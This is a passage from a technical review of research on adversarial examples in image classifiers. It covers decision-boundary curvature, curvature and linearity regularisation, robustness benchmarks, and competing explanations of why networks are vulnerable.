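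The test was also easier than the 2016 experiment on ImageNet, where the universal perturbation was only a tenth as long as the random noise needed to fool the classifier on most images. For ImageNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues relied on pictures of normal sections. CaffeNet's boundary bends strongly towards the images along the universal perturbation from the 2016 algorithm, but is almost flat along random directions. The algorithm finds this perturbation without computing curvature.

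The curved subspace could also explain why VGG-F, retrained in 2016 to resist some universal perturbations, was still vulnerable to others, and why a perturbation made for one network can work on another. Different random vectors from $S_c$ had a cosine of less than 0.1 with one another but worked about equally well, so learning to resist some would not protect a network from others. The curved subspaces of LeNet and Network in Network had several directions nearly in common, many more than two random subspaces would. In another set of pictures, VGG-16's boundary bends towards most images along a direction computed from CaffeNet.

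### Flat, curved and negatively curved

The claims of 2016 and 2017 seem to contradict each other. In 2016, Fawzi and colleagues explained networks' robustness to random noise by the low curvature of their decision boundaries. In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wrote that large curvature causes the vulnerability to universal perturbations, and contrasted this with explanations based on low flexibility, linearity or flatness. Two of those three explanations came from their own laboratory. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), Tramèr and colleagues had also blamed curvature near the data, but for attacks made without access to the network's parameters.

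The claims are compatible because they concern different directions. For example, a boundary point might have 3,071 principal curvatures, of which 2,800 are 0, 100 are +1 and 171 are −1. Their average is −0.023, so along a random direction the boundary is nearly flat and bends very slightly away from the image. Along any of the 100 positive directions, it bends towards the image with a curvature of 1. If those directions are roughly the same for most images, a vector made from them can be a universal perturbation.

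The slightly negative average curvature may also partly explain why, in the 2016 measurements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, semi-random noise confined to 1% of the dimensions had to be 4% to 10% longer than the $\sqrt{d/m}$ rule predicts.

The 2017 results are harder to reconcile with the uniform flatness condition in the 2016 theorem. That condition limits the boundary's curvature at every point and in every direction, so it fails if the boundary bends too sharply anywhere. From a random slice of VGG-F's boundary, Fawzi and colleagues had estimated that the condition was satisfied for subspaces with 0.1% of ImageNet's dimensions, which requires a radius of curvature of at least 5,000 boundary distances. CaffeNet's universal perturbation, at 40 boundary distances, suggests a much smaller radius. If the boundary met the perturbation purely by bending, the radius along that direction would be about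 $(40^2 + 1)/2 = 800$. This is a rough estimate for a different network, but it shows how much a random slice can underestimate the sharpest bends.

The $\sqrt{d/m}$ rule does not require such strict flatness. The 2018 condition of Franceschi and colleagues allows a few strongly curved directions and agrees better with the measured curvature.

Moosavi Dezfooli kept the 2016 theorem in his thesis but added that random slices can miss a small set of strongly curved directions. He also distinguished flatness from the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed. A boundary is the set of inputs where two scores are equal, and it can be flat even if the scores are highly nonlinear on both sides of it.

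In their 2017 analysis, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that a robust classifier must not have a shared subspace of positively curved directions. As a defense, they proposed adding a term to the training objective to suppress any such subspace.

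## 2018–2026: flatter boundaries as a defence

*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, which the EPFL group published in November 2018, proposes a simpler method than the group's 2017 training term. It penalises the curvature of the training loss near each training image separately, rather than the curvature of the decision boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues arrived at the method by studying adversarial training, the only defence that had so far withstood every attack tried on it.

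### What adversarial training does to the loss

The loss $\ell(x)$ measures how badly a network's scores fit the correct label of an image $x$. Ordinary training minimises its average over the training images. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss within a size limit:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta)\right] .$$

At every training step, an attack searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss most, and the network then trains on the perturbed image. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several gradient steps and brings the perturbation back within the limit after each one. Each of these steps requires another backward pass through the network, so training takes several times as much computation as usual.

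Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned an 18-layer ResNet on images perturbed by DeepFool, as the group had done with smaller networks in 2015. They trained for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. In random slices, the decision boundary moved away from the images and became flatter. They also computed the eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian $H$ at 100 test images. A few of the 3,072 eigenvalues were large before fine-tuning and considerably smaller afterwards.

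Because exact second derivatives are of little use for a piecewise linear network, they compared the gradients at two points a distance $h$ apart:

$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla \ell(x+hz) - \nabla \ell(x)}{h} .$$

Fine-tuning also narrowed the gap between single-step and multi-step attacks. With perturbations of up to 4 brightness levels, the original network's accuracy was 38.0% under the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step, and 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. The fine-tuned network's accuracy was 61.0% and 56.9%, respectively. If the loss is nearly linear, the first gradient points towards the worst perturbation, so more steps gain little.

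### How curvature shortens the distance

Let $t$ be the loss at which the label changes, which is $\log 2$ for two classes, and $c = t - \ell(x)$ the increase an attacker needs. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at $x$, $\nu > 0$ the largest eigenvalue of $H$ and $u$ its eigenvector. Along a line on which the loss starts with slope $s$ and curves upwards at the rate $\nu$, it has risen by $c$ after a distance of

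$$D(s) = \frac{\sqrt{s^2 + 2\nu c} - s}{\nu} .$$

If the loss is quadratic near $x$, the length of the minimal perturbation $r^*$ lies between $D(\|g\|)$ and $D(|g^\top u|)$.

With $c = 1$ and $\|g\| = 1$, a linear loss puts the boundary at distance 1. If the loss curves upwards with $\nu = 4$ along the gradient, both bounds on that distance equal $(\sqrt{9} - 1)/4 = 0.5$.

Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed linearity for adversarial examples, whereas here linearity protects against them. Both can be true because the distance for a linear loss is $c/\|g\|$, which is small when the gradient is large, and upward curvature makes it smaller still. A robust network therefore needs a small gradient as well as low curvature.

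### Two kinds of curvature

The curvature of the loss and the curvature of the decision boundary are related but different. Take two classes, with $F$ again as the rival's score minus the correct class's. The loss is $\ell = \log(1+e^F)$, and with $p$ as the rival's predicted probability, its Hessian is

$$H_\ell = p\,H_F + p(1-p)\,\nabla F\, \nabla F^\top .$$

At the boundary, the second term acts only along the normal, so only the first describes how the boundary bends. A linear classifier has $H_F = 0$ and a flat boundary, but its loss still curves as the input moves towards that boundary.

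The second term matters in practice. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the average cosine between the gradient and the direction in which the loss curves most rose from 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning to 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. Much of the strongest remaining curvature therefore lies roughly perpendicular to the boundary, where it affects the distance to the boundary but not its shape. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) still approximates boundary curvature by the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian, which can confuse the boundary's curvature with the loss's. Work on "flat minima", such as that discussed in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), concerns the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's parameters rather than its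 input.

### The curvature penalty

The sum of the squared eigenvalues of $H$ equals the average of $\|Hz\|_2^2$ over random directions $z$ with standard normal entries. Estimating this average would take many gradient computations, most of them spent on flat directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead used one direction that tends to be strongly curved, the sign of the gradient scaled to length 1:

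$$L_r = \left\|\nabla \ell(x+hz) - \nabla \ell(x)\right\|_2^2, \qquad z = \frac{\text{sign}(\nabla \ell(x))}{\|\text{sign}(\nabla \ell(x))\|_2} .$$

Their method, CURE, minimises $\ell + \beta L_r$, where $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. It fine-tunes an ordinarily trained network for 20 epochs, raising $h$ from 0 to 1.5 over the first five. (The paper gives pixel values from 0 to 255, but $h$ seems more likely to be on a scale from 0 to 1. A step of 1.5 would then change each value by about 7 brightness levels, close to the attack limit of 8, rather than by only 0.03.) Computing the penalty takes two backward passes, while a strong attack takes around ten.

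The table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and on images perturbed by 20 steps of PGD, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The figures for adversarial training come from earlier work.

| Training | Clean: ResNet-18 | Clean: Wide ResNet | Attacked: ResNet-18 | Attacked: Wide ResNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 94.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CURE | 81.2% | 83.1% | 36.3% | 41.4% |
| Adversarial | 79.4% | 87.3% | 43.7% | 45.8% |

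On SVHN, with a limit of 12, CURE reached 28.4% and adversarial training 33%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called the two methods comparable, though CURE was 4 to 7 percentage points behind in every test. They suggested that the gap arose because adversarial training also has higher-order effects that their quadratic analysis does not capture, or because they had chosen $h$ and $\beta$ badly.

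They concluded that lower curvature causes the robustness of adversarially trained networks. Their evidence was that CURE produced nearly the same curvature profile as adversarial fine-tuning, and that robustness rose as curvature fell. But $L_r$ also falls if the gradients at both points become smaller. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty improves robustness without training on adversarial examples, but it does not separate the effect of lower curvature from that of smaller gradients.

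### Robust networks and hidden gradients

A network's loss can be flat around an image because its scores change slowly, which puts the boundary far away, or because the network is extremely confident. Suppose the correct class leads by 5, so $F = -5$, and all the network's scores are multiplied by 10. This changes no labels, so the boundary stays where it was. But the gradient of the loss contains the factor $p$, which drops from 0.007 to about $2 \times 10^{-22}$. The loss is now almost flat, and computers may round its gradient to zero. An attack that follows this gradient makes no progress, even if the boundary is very close.

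*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) reports that an iterated attack on the usual loss reduced the accuracy of one published CIFAR-10 network only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while other attacks brought it down to 40.22%. Dividing the network's scores by a constant, which changes no decision, also made PGD on the usual loss much more effective.

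The gradient can also mislead an attacker when the loss is jagged. Qin, Martens and colleagues observed this in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019), in networks trained against weak attacks. Their Wide ResNet, trained with one or two PGD steps per image, kept a clean accuracy of about 84% but scored 0.0% under a strong attack. Training had made the loss so irregular near the images that a short attack could not find how to increase it. Training with four steps raised accuracy under the strong attack to 45.91%, and sixteen steps raised it only to 46.14%.

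A curvature penalty discourages gradient masking by a jagged loss surface, but not by a saturated loss, which is flat. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore tried other attacks on their Wide ResNet. PGD with 40 and 100 steps reduced its accuracy to 41.1%, barely lower than with 20 steps. SPSA, which estimates the gradient from loss values instead of getting it from the network, reduced accuracy to 44.5%. If CURE had only masked the gradient, SPSA should have reduced accuracy further than PGD did.

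### Penalising nonlinearity directly

Qin and colleagues, a team at DeepMind and Google that included Alhussein Fawzi, measured how far the loss departs from a straight line anywhere within the attack limit:

$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \left|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^\top \nabla \ell(x)\right| .$$

For the networks with jagged losses this was about 10, and for those that had trained with four or more PGD steps about 0.1. By the triangle inequality, no permitted perturbation can change the loss by more than $|\delta^\top \nabla \ell(x)| + \gamma(\epsilon, x)$, the part the gradient predicts plus the greatest possible departure from it. Their local linearity regulariser penalises both parts:

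$$\ell(x) + \lambda\,\gamma(\epsilon,x) + \mu\left|\delta_*^\top \nabla \ell(x)\right| ,$$

where $\delta_*$ is the perturbation at which the linear prediction is worst, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are weights. Finding $\delta_*$ takes a search, as in adversarial training, but a shorter one. CURE compares two gradients along one chosen direction, whereas this method compares loss values and looks for the worst direction.

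Qin and colleagues also proved that, when a quadratic approximation is accurate, a small $\gamma$ limits the slope of the usual classification loss. The loss is a curved function of the scores, so if the scores change quickly, it can stay nearly straight only when the network is already almost certain of its label. Without the slope term ($\mu = 0$) and with two search steps, a CIFAR-10 network still reached 44.50% accuracy under their strongest attack. The proof makes it harder to credit CURE's success to low curvature alone.

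They retrained the competing methods on the same Wide ResNet, with a smooth activation function and an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy against robustness.

| Training | Clean | Weak attack | Strongest attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial | 85.11% | 56.76% | 48.79% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 48.56% | 45.43% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 51.63% | 49.48% |
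| Local linearity | 86.83% | 54.24% | 51.13% |

The two flatness penalties lost about 3 points each between the weak and the strongest attack, and adversarial training lost 8. Robustness is thus easier to measure when the loss is more linear, since an attack that needs little compute gives nearly the right answer. CURE also did much better here than an already published CURE network, which scored 37.57% under the same attack. Qin and colleagues attributed the improvement largely to a better learning-rate schedule.

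On ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 4/255, the linearity penalty gave 47.0% accuracy under attack and adversarial training gave 39.7%. Training with the penalty took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. The attack was weaker than trying every wrong class in turn, which would have taken too much computation with a thousand classes. At 16/255, both methods scored about 6% under attack, but accuracy on clean images was 51.2% with the penalty and 64.1% with adversarial training.

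### Reassessment and current results

The 2020 paper on reliable evaluation introduced AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks, and ran it on 49 networks. Their accuracy under attack was lower than originally reported in all but one case, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. CURE's Wide ResNet fell from 41.4% to 38.50% and its ResNet-18 from 36.3% to 33.70%. The standard adversarially trained network also fell, from 47.04% to 44.04%. The exception was the local linearity network, which scored 52.84% against a reported 52.81%.

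These results support the view that both penalties produce real robustness. On the CURE Wide ResNet, the most effective single attack used gradients, while the random-search attack left 47.69% of images correctly classified. When a network's gradients are misleading, random search tends to be more effective than attacks that use gradients. Against one other defence in the same test, random search left 20.44% of images correctly classified, while the gradient attacks left between 32% and 79%.

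Neither penalty replaced adversarial training. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public ranking based on AutoAttack. In April 2026, its best CIFAR-10 network was an adversarially trained Wide ResNet that learned from an additional 300 million synthetic images. It had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255 and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first. Robust networks remain less accurate than ordinary ones on clean images. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), robust CIFAR-10 networks classify 82% to 94% of these images correctly, compared with 99.44% for leading ordinary networks.

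Robustness is also still being overestimated. MeanSparse, an operation added to the leading network after training, appeared to raise its score under AutoAttack to 75.28%. An attack that replaces MeanSparse with a smooth substitute when computing gradients reduced the score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists a similar drop, from 44.78% to 42.25%, compared with 42.66% for the original network.

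Researchers now use low curvature mostly to support other methods or for other purposes:

- *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) builds it into the network's activation functions, to stop robustness on new images from declining late in training.
- *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) adds a linearity penalty to prevent cheap adversarial training from suddenly failing.
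- *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) limits a network's curvature in order to guarantee a minimum distance to the boundary.
- *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) penalises curvature along features that predict the label only by accident, and uses smooth activations because the penalty would vanish in a piecewise linear network.
- *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) aims at stable explanations of a network's decisions, and prefers indirect methods because explicit penalties are expensive to compute.

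### The boundary measured again in 2026

The CURE paper had examined the boundary itself only in random slices. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured it in many directions. For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then for the shortest one perpendicular to the first, then for the shortest one perpendicular to both, and so on. They kept the pixel values of every perturbed image within the permitted range.

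They found 50 such directions for each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of a 50-layer ResNet and a larger Wide ResNet. The table gives accuracy when each image is perturbed by a given ℓ2 length along its first or tenth direction, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Length | Ordinary: first | Ordinary: tenth | Adversarial: first | Adversarial: tenth |
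| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

With the ordinary network, a length of 0.5 was enough in any of the ten directions to fool it on every image.

The 50 directions are hard to explain with flat boundaries, since a step perpendicular to a flat boundary's normal vector never reaches it. Ten classes give nine rival boundaries, and if all were flat, an exact search would find at most nine directions. Either the boundaries bend towards the image along many directions, or the search often misses the shortest perturbation. The second may be true to some extent, because the search is approximate.

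Paiton and colleagues then drew 100 random directions from each subspace spanned by the perturbations found so far, and located the boundary along each direction. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly but less than proportionally as they added dimensions, with most of the growth in the first few. It seldom jumped between the original directions, so the nearby boundary forms a large continuous surface. They excluded directions where the boundary lay outside the permitted pixel range, up to 60% of the sample for the ordinary network and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one, so the averages describe the nearer parts of the boundary.

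To measure curvature, they used a ResNet-50 with smooth activations, so that second derivatives exist. They report principal curvatures at 50 boundary points (their appendix describes 50 images with ten directions each). Every point had both positive and negative curvatures. Near images, the ordinary network's average curvature tended to be negative, as the EPFL group had found in 2017. The boundary was much more curved within subspaces of close directions than within random ones, which confirms that random slices miss the sharpest bends.

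Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images and flattened it. The flattening was greater near test images than halfway between two of them, and clearer within the subspaces of close directions than in random ones. The results were largely similar on MNIST and similar for the larger network, though Paiton and colleagues checked that network's curvature on only ten images. Training method mattered far more than architecture. These measurements of the boundary itself support the 2018 claim that vulnerable networks have more curved boundaries. The evidence is still correlational, since adversarial training changes distance and curvature together.

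### Corrected formulas and contested claims

Paiton and colleagues also criticise earlier curvature formulas, three of them from the EPFL group. The 2017 analysis of universal perturbations does not divide by the gradient's length. The 2018 paper uses the Hessian of the loss, which describes a different surface. Moosavi Dezfooli's thesis gives $P H_F P / \|\nabla F\|_2$ with $P = I - \nabla F\,\nabla F^\top$, but this $P$ removes the normal component only if the gradient has length 1. A 2016 formula by Poole and colleagues scales $P$ correctly but gives $n$ curvatures for $n$ pixel values, although a boundary has only $n - 1$. Paiton and colleagues' method writes the boundary locally as the graph of a function of $n - 1$ variables and computes the curvatures of that graph.

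They tested the formulas on spheres of radius $r$, where every principal curvature is $1/r$. Their own method was exact up to rounding. The average error was at most 5 for Poole's formula and as high as 150,000 for the formula from the thesis.

The corrections are less damaging than they appear from these numbers. All of the errors for Poole's formula equal $1/(nr)$, the error that one extra zero among $n$ curvatures would produce. For a CIFAR-10 image, the extra zero would be one value in 3,072. For a circle of radius 1 defined by $F = x^\top x$, the formula in the thesis gives the correct value, 1, and a false value, 9, along the normal. The error in the average should then be 4, but Paiton and colleagues report 24, so their implementation may differ from the printed formula. The thesis describes $P$ as a projection, so the missing scaling may be an error only in the printed formula and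 not in the thesis's computations.

Paiton and colleagues also argue that projecting the Hessian cannot give the right curvatures. However, their own derivation contains the same result, that the curvature in directions along the boundary is the Hessian of $F$ divided by the gradient's length, up to sign. They concede that earlier papers may have computed correct values for their cases. The 2017 description of a boundary with a few strongly curved directions and a slightly negative average curvature does not depend on the disputed details.

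Another correction concerns estimates of how many dimensions adversarial examples lie in. Tramèr and colleagues in 2017, and another group in 2018, tested sets of perpendicular perturbations but clipped the pixel values before passing the images to the network. Clipping changes a perturbation's direction. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedures on 100 MNIST images, no pair of perturbations was still exactly perpendicular, which undermines the earlier estimates.

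They see their results as evidence against Szegedy and colleagues' proposal of isolated pockets, and against a 2019 proposal that sharp protrusions of the boundary were to blame. The smooth growth of the distances supports both conclusions well for the part of the boundary nearest an image. But the search covered 50 of 3,072 dimensions and located one crossing along each sampled direction, so it could have missed small pockets elsewhere.

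## 2018–2026: competing explanations of vulnerability

A classifier is vulnerable if its decision boundary lies close to the images. The EPFL group measured how close the boundary is and in which directions, but those measurements do not explain why training puts it there. The boundary's shape could be part of the answer, since the group's 2018 analysis showed that upward curvature of the loss shortens the distance. But in a footnote to their 2020 review, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues caution that a curved boundary is not in general easier to attack than a flat one. Vulnerability depends on the distance, and in neural networks the curved directions merely seem to correlate with the directions of attack. Other researchers have looked for the cause in overfitting, the number of dimensions, errors under random noise and the training data.

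### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, started with an objection to the linearity argument. A perturbation's effect on a linear score grows with the number of pixels, but so does the score itself, so the ratio between them need not change. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear support vector machine at each size to tell 3s from 7s. Both machines had an error rate of 2.7%. The ℓ2 norm needed to fool them on 99% of digits rose from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the norm of the digits, and the perturbations were just as visible. (The EPFL group's $\sqrt{d}$ rule escapes this objection because it compares the perturbation with random noise, not with the image.)

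They also constructed a task on which a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs is not fragile. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. An image reaches the decision boundary only when its right half is turned grey, and then a person could not name the class either.

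Tanay and Griffin concluded that a linear classifier becomes vulnerable when its boundary tilts towards the data. Suppose two classes lie at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_1 = -1$, and a second coordinate $x_2$ barely varies, with a standard deviation of 0.001. The boundary $x_1 = 0$ is 1 unit from both classes. Rotating it by 89° gives approximately the score $0.017\,x_1 + x_2$. The score still has the right sign for nearly every point, because $|x_2|$ rarely exceeds 0.003. But the boundary is now only 0.017 units away, and the shortest path to it runs almost entirely along $x_2$, which contains no information about the class.

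They measured the tilt by the angle $\delta$ between the classifier's weight vector and the line through the two class means. For an error-free linear classifier whose boundary passes midway between the means, the average distance to the boundary is $\tfrac{1}{2}\|\mathbb{E}_1[x] - \mathbb{E}_{-1}[x]\|_2 \cos\delta$. Without the cosine, this is the upper limit the EPFL group proved in 2015 for two equally common classes. The two results are therefore consistent, and tilting is one way a classifier can fall short of the limit.

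On the 3s and 7s, the angle ranged from about 4° with the strongest regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights, to 83° with the weakest. With weak regularisation, the training error approached zero while the test error rose, and the perturbations became faint, fine-grained noise like the noise that fools GoogLeNet. Tanay and Griffin hypothesised that deep networks overfit in a similar way, through a nonlinear form of tilting.

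They did not test this on deep networks, and one of their results suggests that tilting does not require overfitting. When they rescaled the pixels before training, the angle rose to about 86°, but the test error was only 1.2%, slightly lower than without rescaling. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) applies the idea to deep networks and conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt along directions in which the data vary little. Adversarial examples would then stay closer to natural images.

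### Limits for every classifier

The 2015 theorems covered only linear and quadratic classifiers. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi and colleagues allowed any classifier but assumed that images come from a smooth generator $g$, a function that turns $d$ independent, normally distributed numbers (a latent vector) into a picture. In the simplest case, smooth means that two latent vectors a distance $t$ apart produce pictures at most $Lt$ apart, for some constant $L$.

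If no class contains more than half of the images, the share of images whose label changes under some perturbation of norm at most $\eta$ is at least

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2} .$$

For $\eta = 2L$, this is 83%. Whether $2L$ is small depends on the norm of the pictures. If they are scaled so that their average norm equals that of the latent vectors, about $\sqrt{d}$, and $L = 1$, the perturbation is 20% of the average norm for $d = 100$ and 2% for $d = 10{,}000$.

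The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Among regions of the latent space with equal probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least probability when every point within distance $t$ is added to it. A region with a probability of at least one half therefore grows to at least $\Phi(t)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function; for $t = 2$, this is 98%. As a result, few latent vectors of any class can be far from all the other classes, and because the generator is smooth, vectors that are close in the latent space produce images that are close too.

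The most robust classifiers under this theorem have flat boundaries in the latent space. Because the generator is nonlinear, the same boundaries can be strongly curved in pixel space, so the theorem does not support the idea that flat boundaries in pixel space are always best.

It also gives one reason why adversarial perturbations transfer between classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on at most a fraction $\delta$ of images, the guarantee for a perturbation that changes both classifiers' labels is only $2\delta$ lower than the guarantee for one classifier.

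To get numerical limits, Fawzi and colleagues trained generators with 100 latent dimensions on SVHN and CIFAR-10 and estimated the generators' smoothness. The table gives the distance, as a fraction of a typical image's norm, within which a quarter of the images change their label. "Generated" means the perturbed image must also be one the generator can produce.

| Classifier | Upper limit | Measured, generated | Measured, any perturbation |
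| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet (SVHN) | 0.36 | 0.033 | 0.0039 |
| ResNet-101 (SVHN) | 0.36 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| Wide ResNet (CIFAR-10) | 0.10 | 0.0059 | 0.00020 |
| Wide ResNet, adversarially trained (CIFAR-10) | 0.10 | 0.0083 | 0.0020 |

The ordinary Wide ResNet is 500 times less robust than the limit allows, and the adversarially trained one is 50 times less robust. The high dimension of images may limit robustness, but it does not explain why existing networks fall so far short of that limit. Fawzi and colleagues treated the limit as a baseline for measuring progress.

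The theorem covers every classifier, including a person sorting pictures, yet human vision seems to withstand small perturbations. Fawzi and colleagues replied that, if so, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with very many latent dimensions. With 100 latent dimensions, there is no contradiction because the theorem's limits on robustness are large. They added that the theorem restricts a perturbation's norm, not how visible it is. It also counts every change of label, including correct ones. For example, a perfect classifier has to change its label at some point as the latent vector of a cat moves to that of a dog.

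### Errors in random noise

The EPFL group had used the distance to the boundary to predict how much random noise a classifier tolerates. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) reversed the calculation in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, using the errors a network makes in noise to work out how close the boundary must be.

Suppose an image lies at distance $D$ from a flat boundary, and one adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each pixel value. Only the noise component along the normal vector can carry the image across. This component also has standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels there are. The error rate is therefore $\mu = \Phi(-D/\sigma)$, which gives

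$$D = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu) .$$

For an error rate of 1% at $\sigma = 0.1$, the distance from the image to the boundary is $0.1 \times 2.33 = 0.23$. A typical noise vector for a CIFAR-10 image has length $0.1 \times \sqrt{3{,}072} = 5.5$, about 24 times that distance. Moving the boundary out to 0.5 would require an error rate of $\Phi(-5)$ in the same noise, or about one in 3.5 million. A network can therefore classify nearly all noisy copies of an image correctly and still have a boundary very close to it.

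Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that projected gradient descent could find. For most images, this distance was close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with boundaries farther away than predicted. In two examples, the attack found errors at distances of 0.159 and 0.189, where the formula gave 0.081 and 0.246, respectively. (0.081 corresponds to an error rate of 2.1%, not the 0.21% the paper states.) Ford and colleagues concluded that the boundary need not have any strange property to explain why adversarial examples are so close.

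For images that already contain noise, they did not need to assume a flat boundary. By the isoperimetric inequality, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, whatever the shape of the error region. A half-space reaches this limit, so no other shape keeps noisy images farther from an error at a given error rate than a flat boundary in pixel space does. The networks they tested were already close to the limit. Adversarial training had moved errors farther away mainly by making them rarer in noise.

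Ford and colleagues' account also led to a quick test for defences, which is to check whether they reduce errors in Gaussian noise. Several published defences that only hid the gradient did not reduce these errors at all. An adversarially trained MNIST network was an exception to the general link between the two kinds of robustness, since it resisted small perturbations better without doing better in noise. They attributed this to the network's decision boundary being far from linear.

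The formula relates adversarial vulnerability to errors in noise through the decision boundary, but it does not explain why networks make errors in noise. Insufficient training on noisy images cannot fully explain them, since a CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of $\sigma = 0.15$ classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

### Vulnerable directions that networks use

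In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018), Jetley, Lord and Torr built on the EPFL group's curvature measurements, using code that Moosavi-Dezfooli provided. For each class, they averaged the Hessians at boundary points between that class and others, then found the directions of greatest curvature in the average. Moving images far enough along a positively curved direction pushed most of them into the class, while moving along a negatively curved direction pushed images out of it. Flat directions had almost no effect. For the Network in Network classifier, one of the "frog" directions is a diamond-striped pattern, and adding a faint version of it to an image of a deer makes the network classify the image as a frog.

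This could explain why universal perturbations have dominant labels, since particular directions lead to particular classes. Subtracting a pattern often had nearly the same effect as adding it, as the curved model of 2017 requires. Jetley and colleagues suggested a partial reason for this symmetry. A black bird and a white bird against a blue sky have opposite contrast but the same label, so a network trained on photographs has to recognise a pattern in either contrast. If they are right, the boundary bends towards images partly because photographs show the same kind of object in opposite contrasts.

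Their main experiment tested whether networks use these directions to classify ordinary images. They selected the $d$ most curved directions for each class and projected every image onto the subspace spanned by those directions, discarding the rest of the image. In many cases, relatively few directions preserved most of the accuracy on both training and test images. The flattest directions were much less useful. The perturbations from DeepFool, the fast gradient sign method and the universal algorithm were also concentrated in the subspaces that mattered for classification.

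This finding and EPFL's 2017 measurement can both be true. In that measurement, only about a tenth of the length of the difference between two images lay in the subspace of shared curved directions, but a network can base its decision on a small part of an image.

Jetley and colleagues could also find the useful directions without computing curvature. They repeated the projection with the main singular vectors of a collection of DeepFool perturbations, which require only gradients, and obtained the same pattern, including on ImageNet. When they confined DeepFool to subspaces that contributed little to classification, it needed much larger perturbations.

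They concluded that suppressing a network's response to the vulnerable directions also reduces its accuracy. As an example, they tested a defence that shrank ImageNet pictures to 100 pixels a side and enlarged them again before passing them to AlexNet. Accuracy fell from 57.8% to 48.1%, and the fooling rate of existing DeepFool perturbations fell from 100% to 41.7%. Making the perturbations ten times as large raised the fooling rate to 88.3%, though their norm was still less than 2% of the images' norm.

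The projections also contradict Tanay and Griffin's hypothesis that vulnerability in deep networks comes from overfitting. Jetley and colleagues found that accuracy on training and test images was nearly identical when the images contained only the most vulnerable directions. A gap appeared only after they added less important directions. If overfitting caused the vulnerability, the most vulnerable directions would have helped on training images but not on test images.

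### Learning from perturbations alone

If networks classify with the same directions that attacks exploit, the perturbations may contain useful information about the classes. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). According to the review by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, the team perturbed all the training images in a subset of ImageNet to fool a network, then replaced each correct label with the one the network gave the perturbed image. For example, a photograph of a dog that the network classified as a cat after perturbation would be labelled a cat in the new training set, even though the label would look wrong to a person.

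Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary images with their correct labels. It was much more accurate than one would expect from a network trained on wrong labels, although it was not robust. The visible content of the training images cannot explain this, because a network that had learned to label dog shapes as cats would misclassify real dogs. The new network must have learned from patterns in the perturbations that also occur in real photographs of the labelled class.

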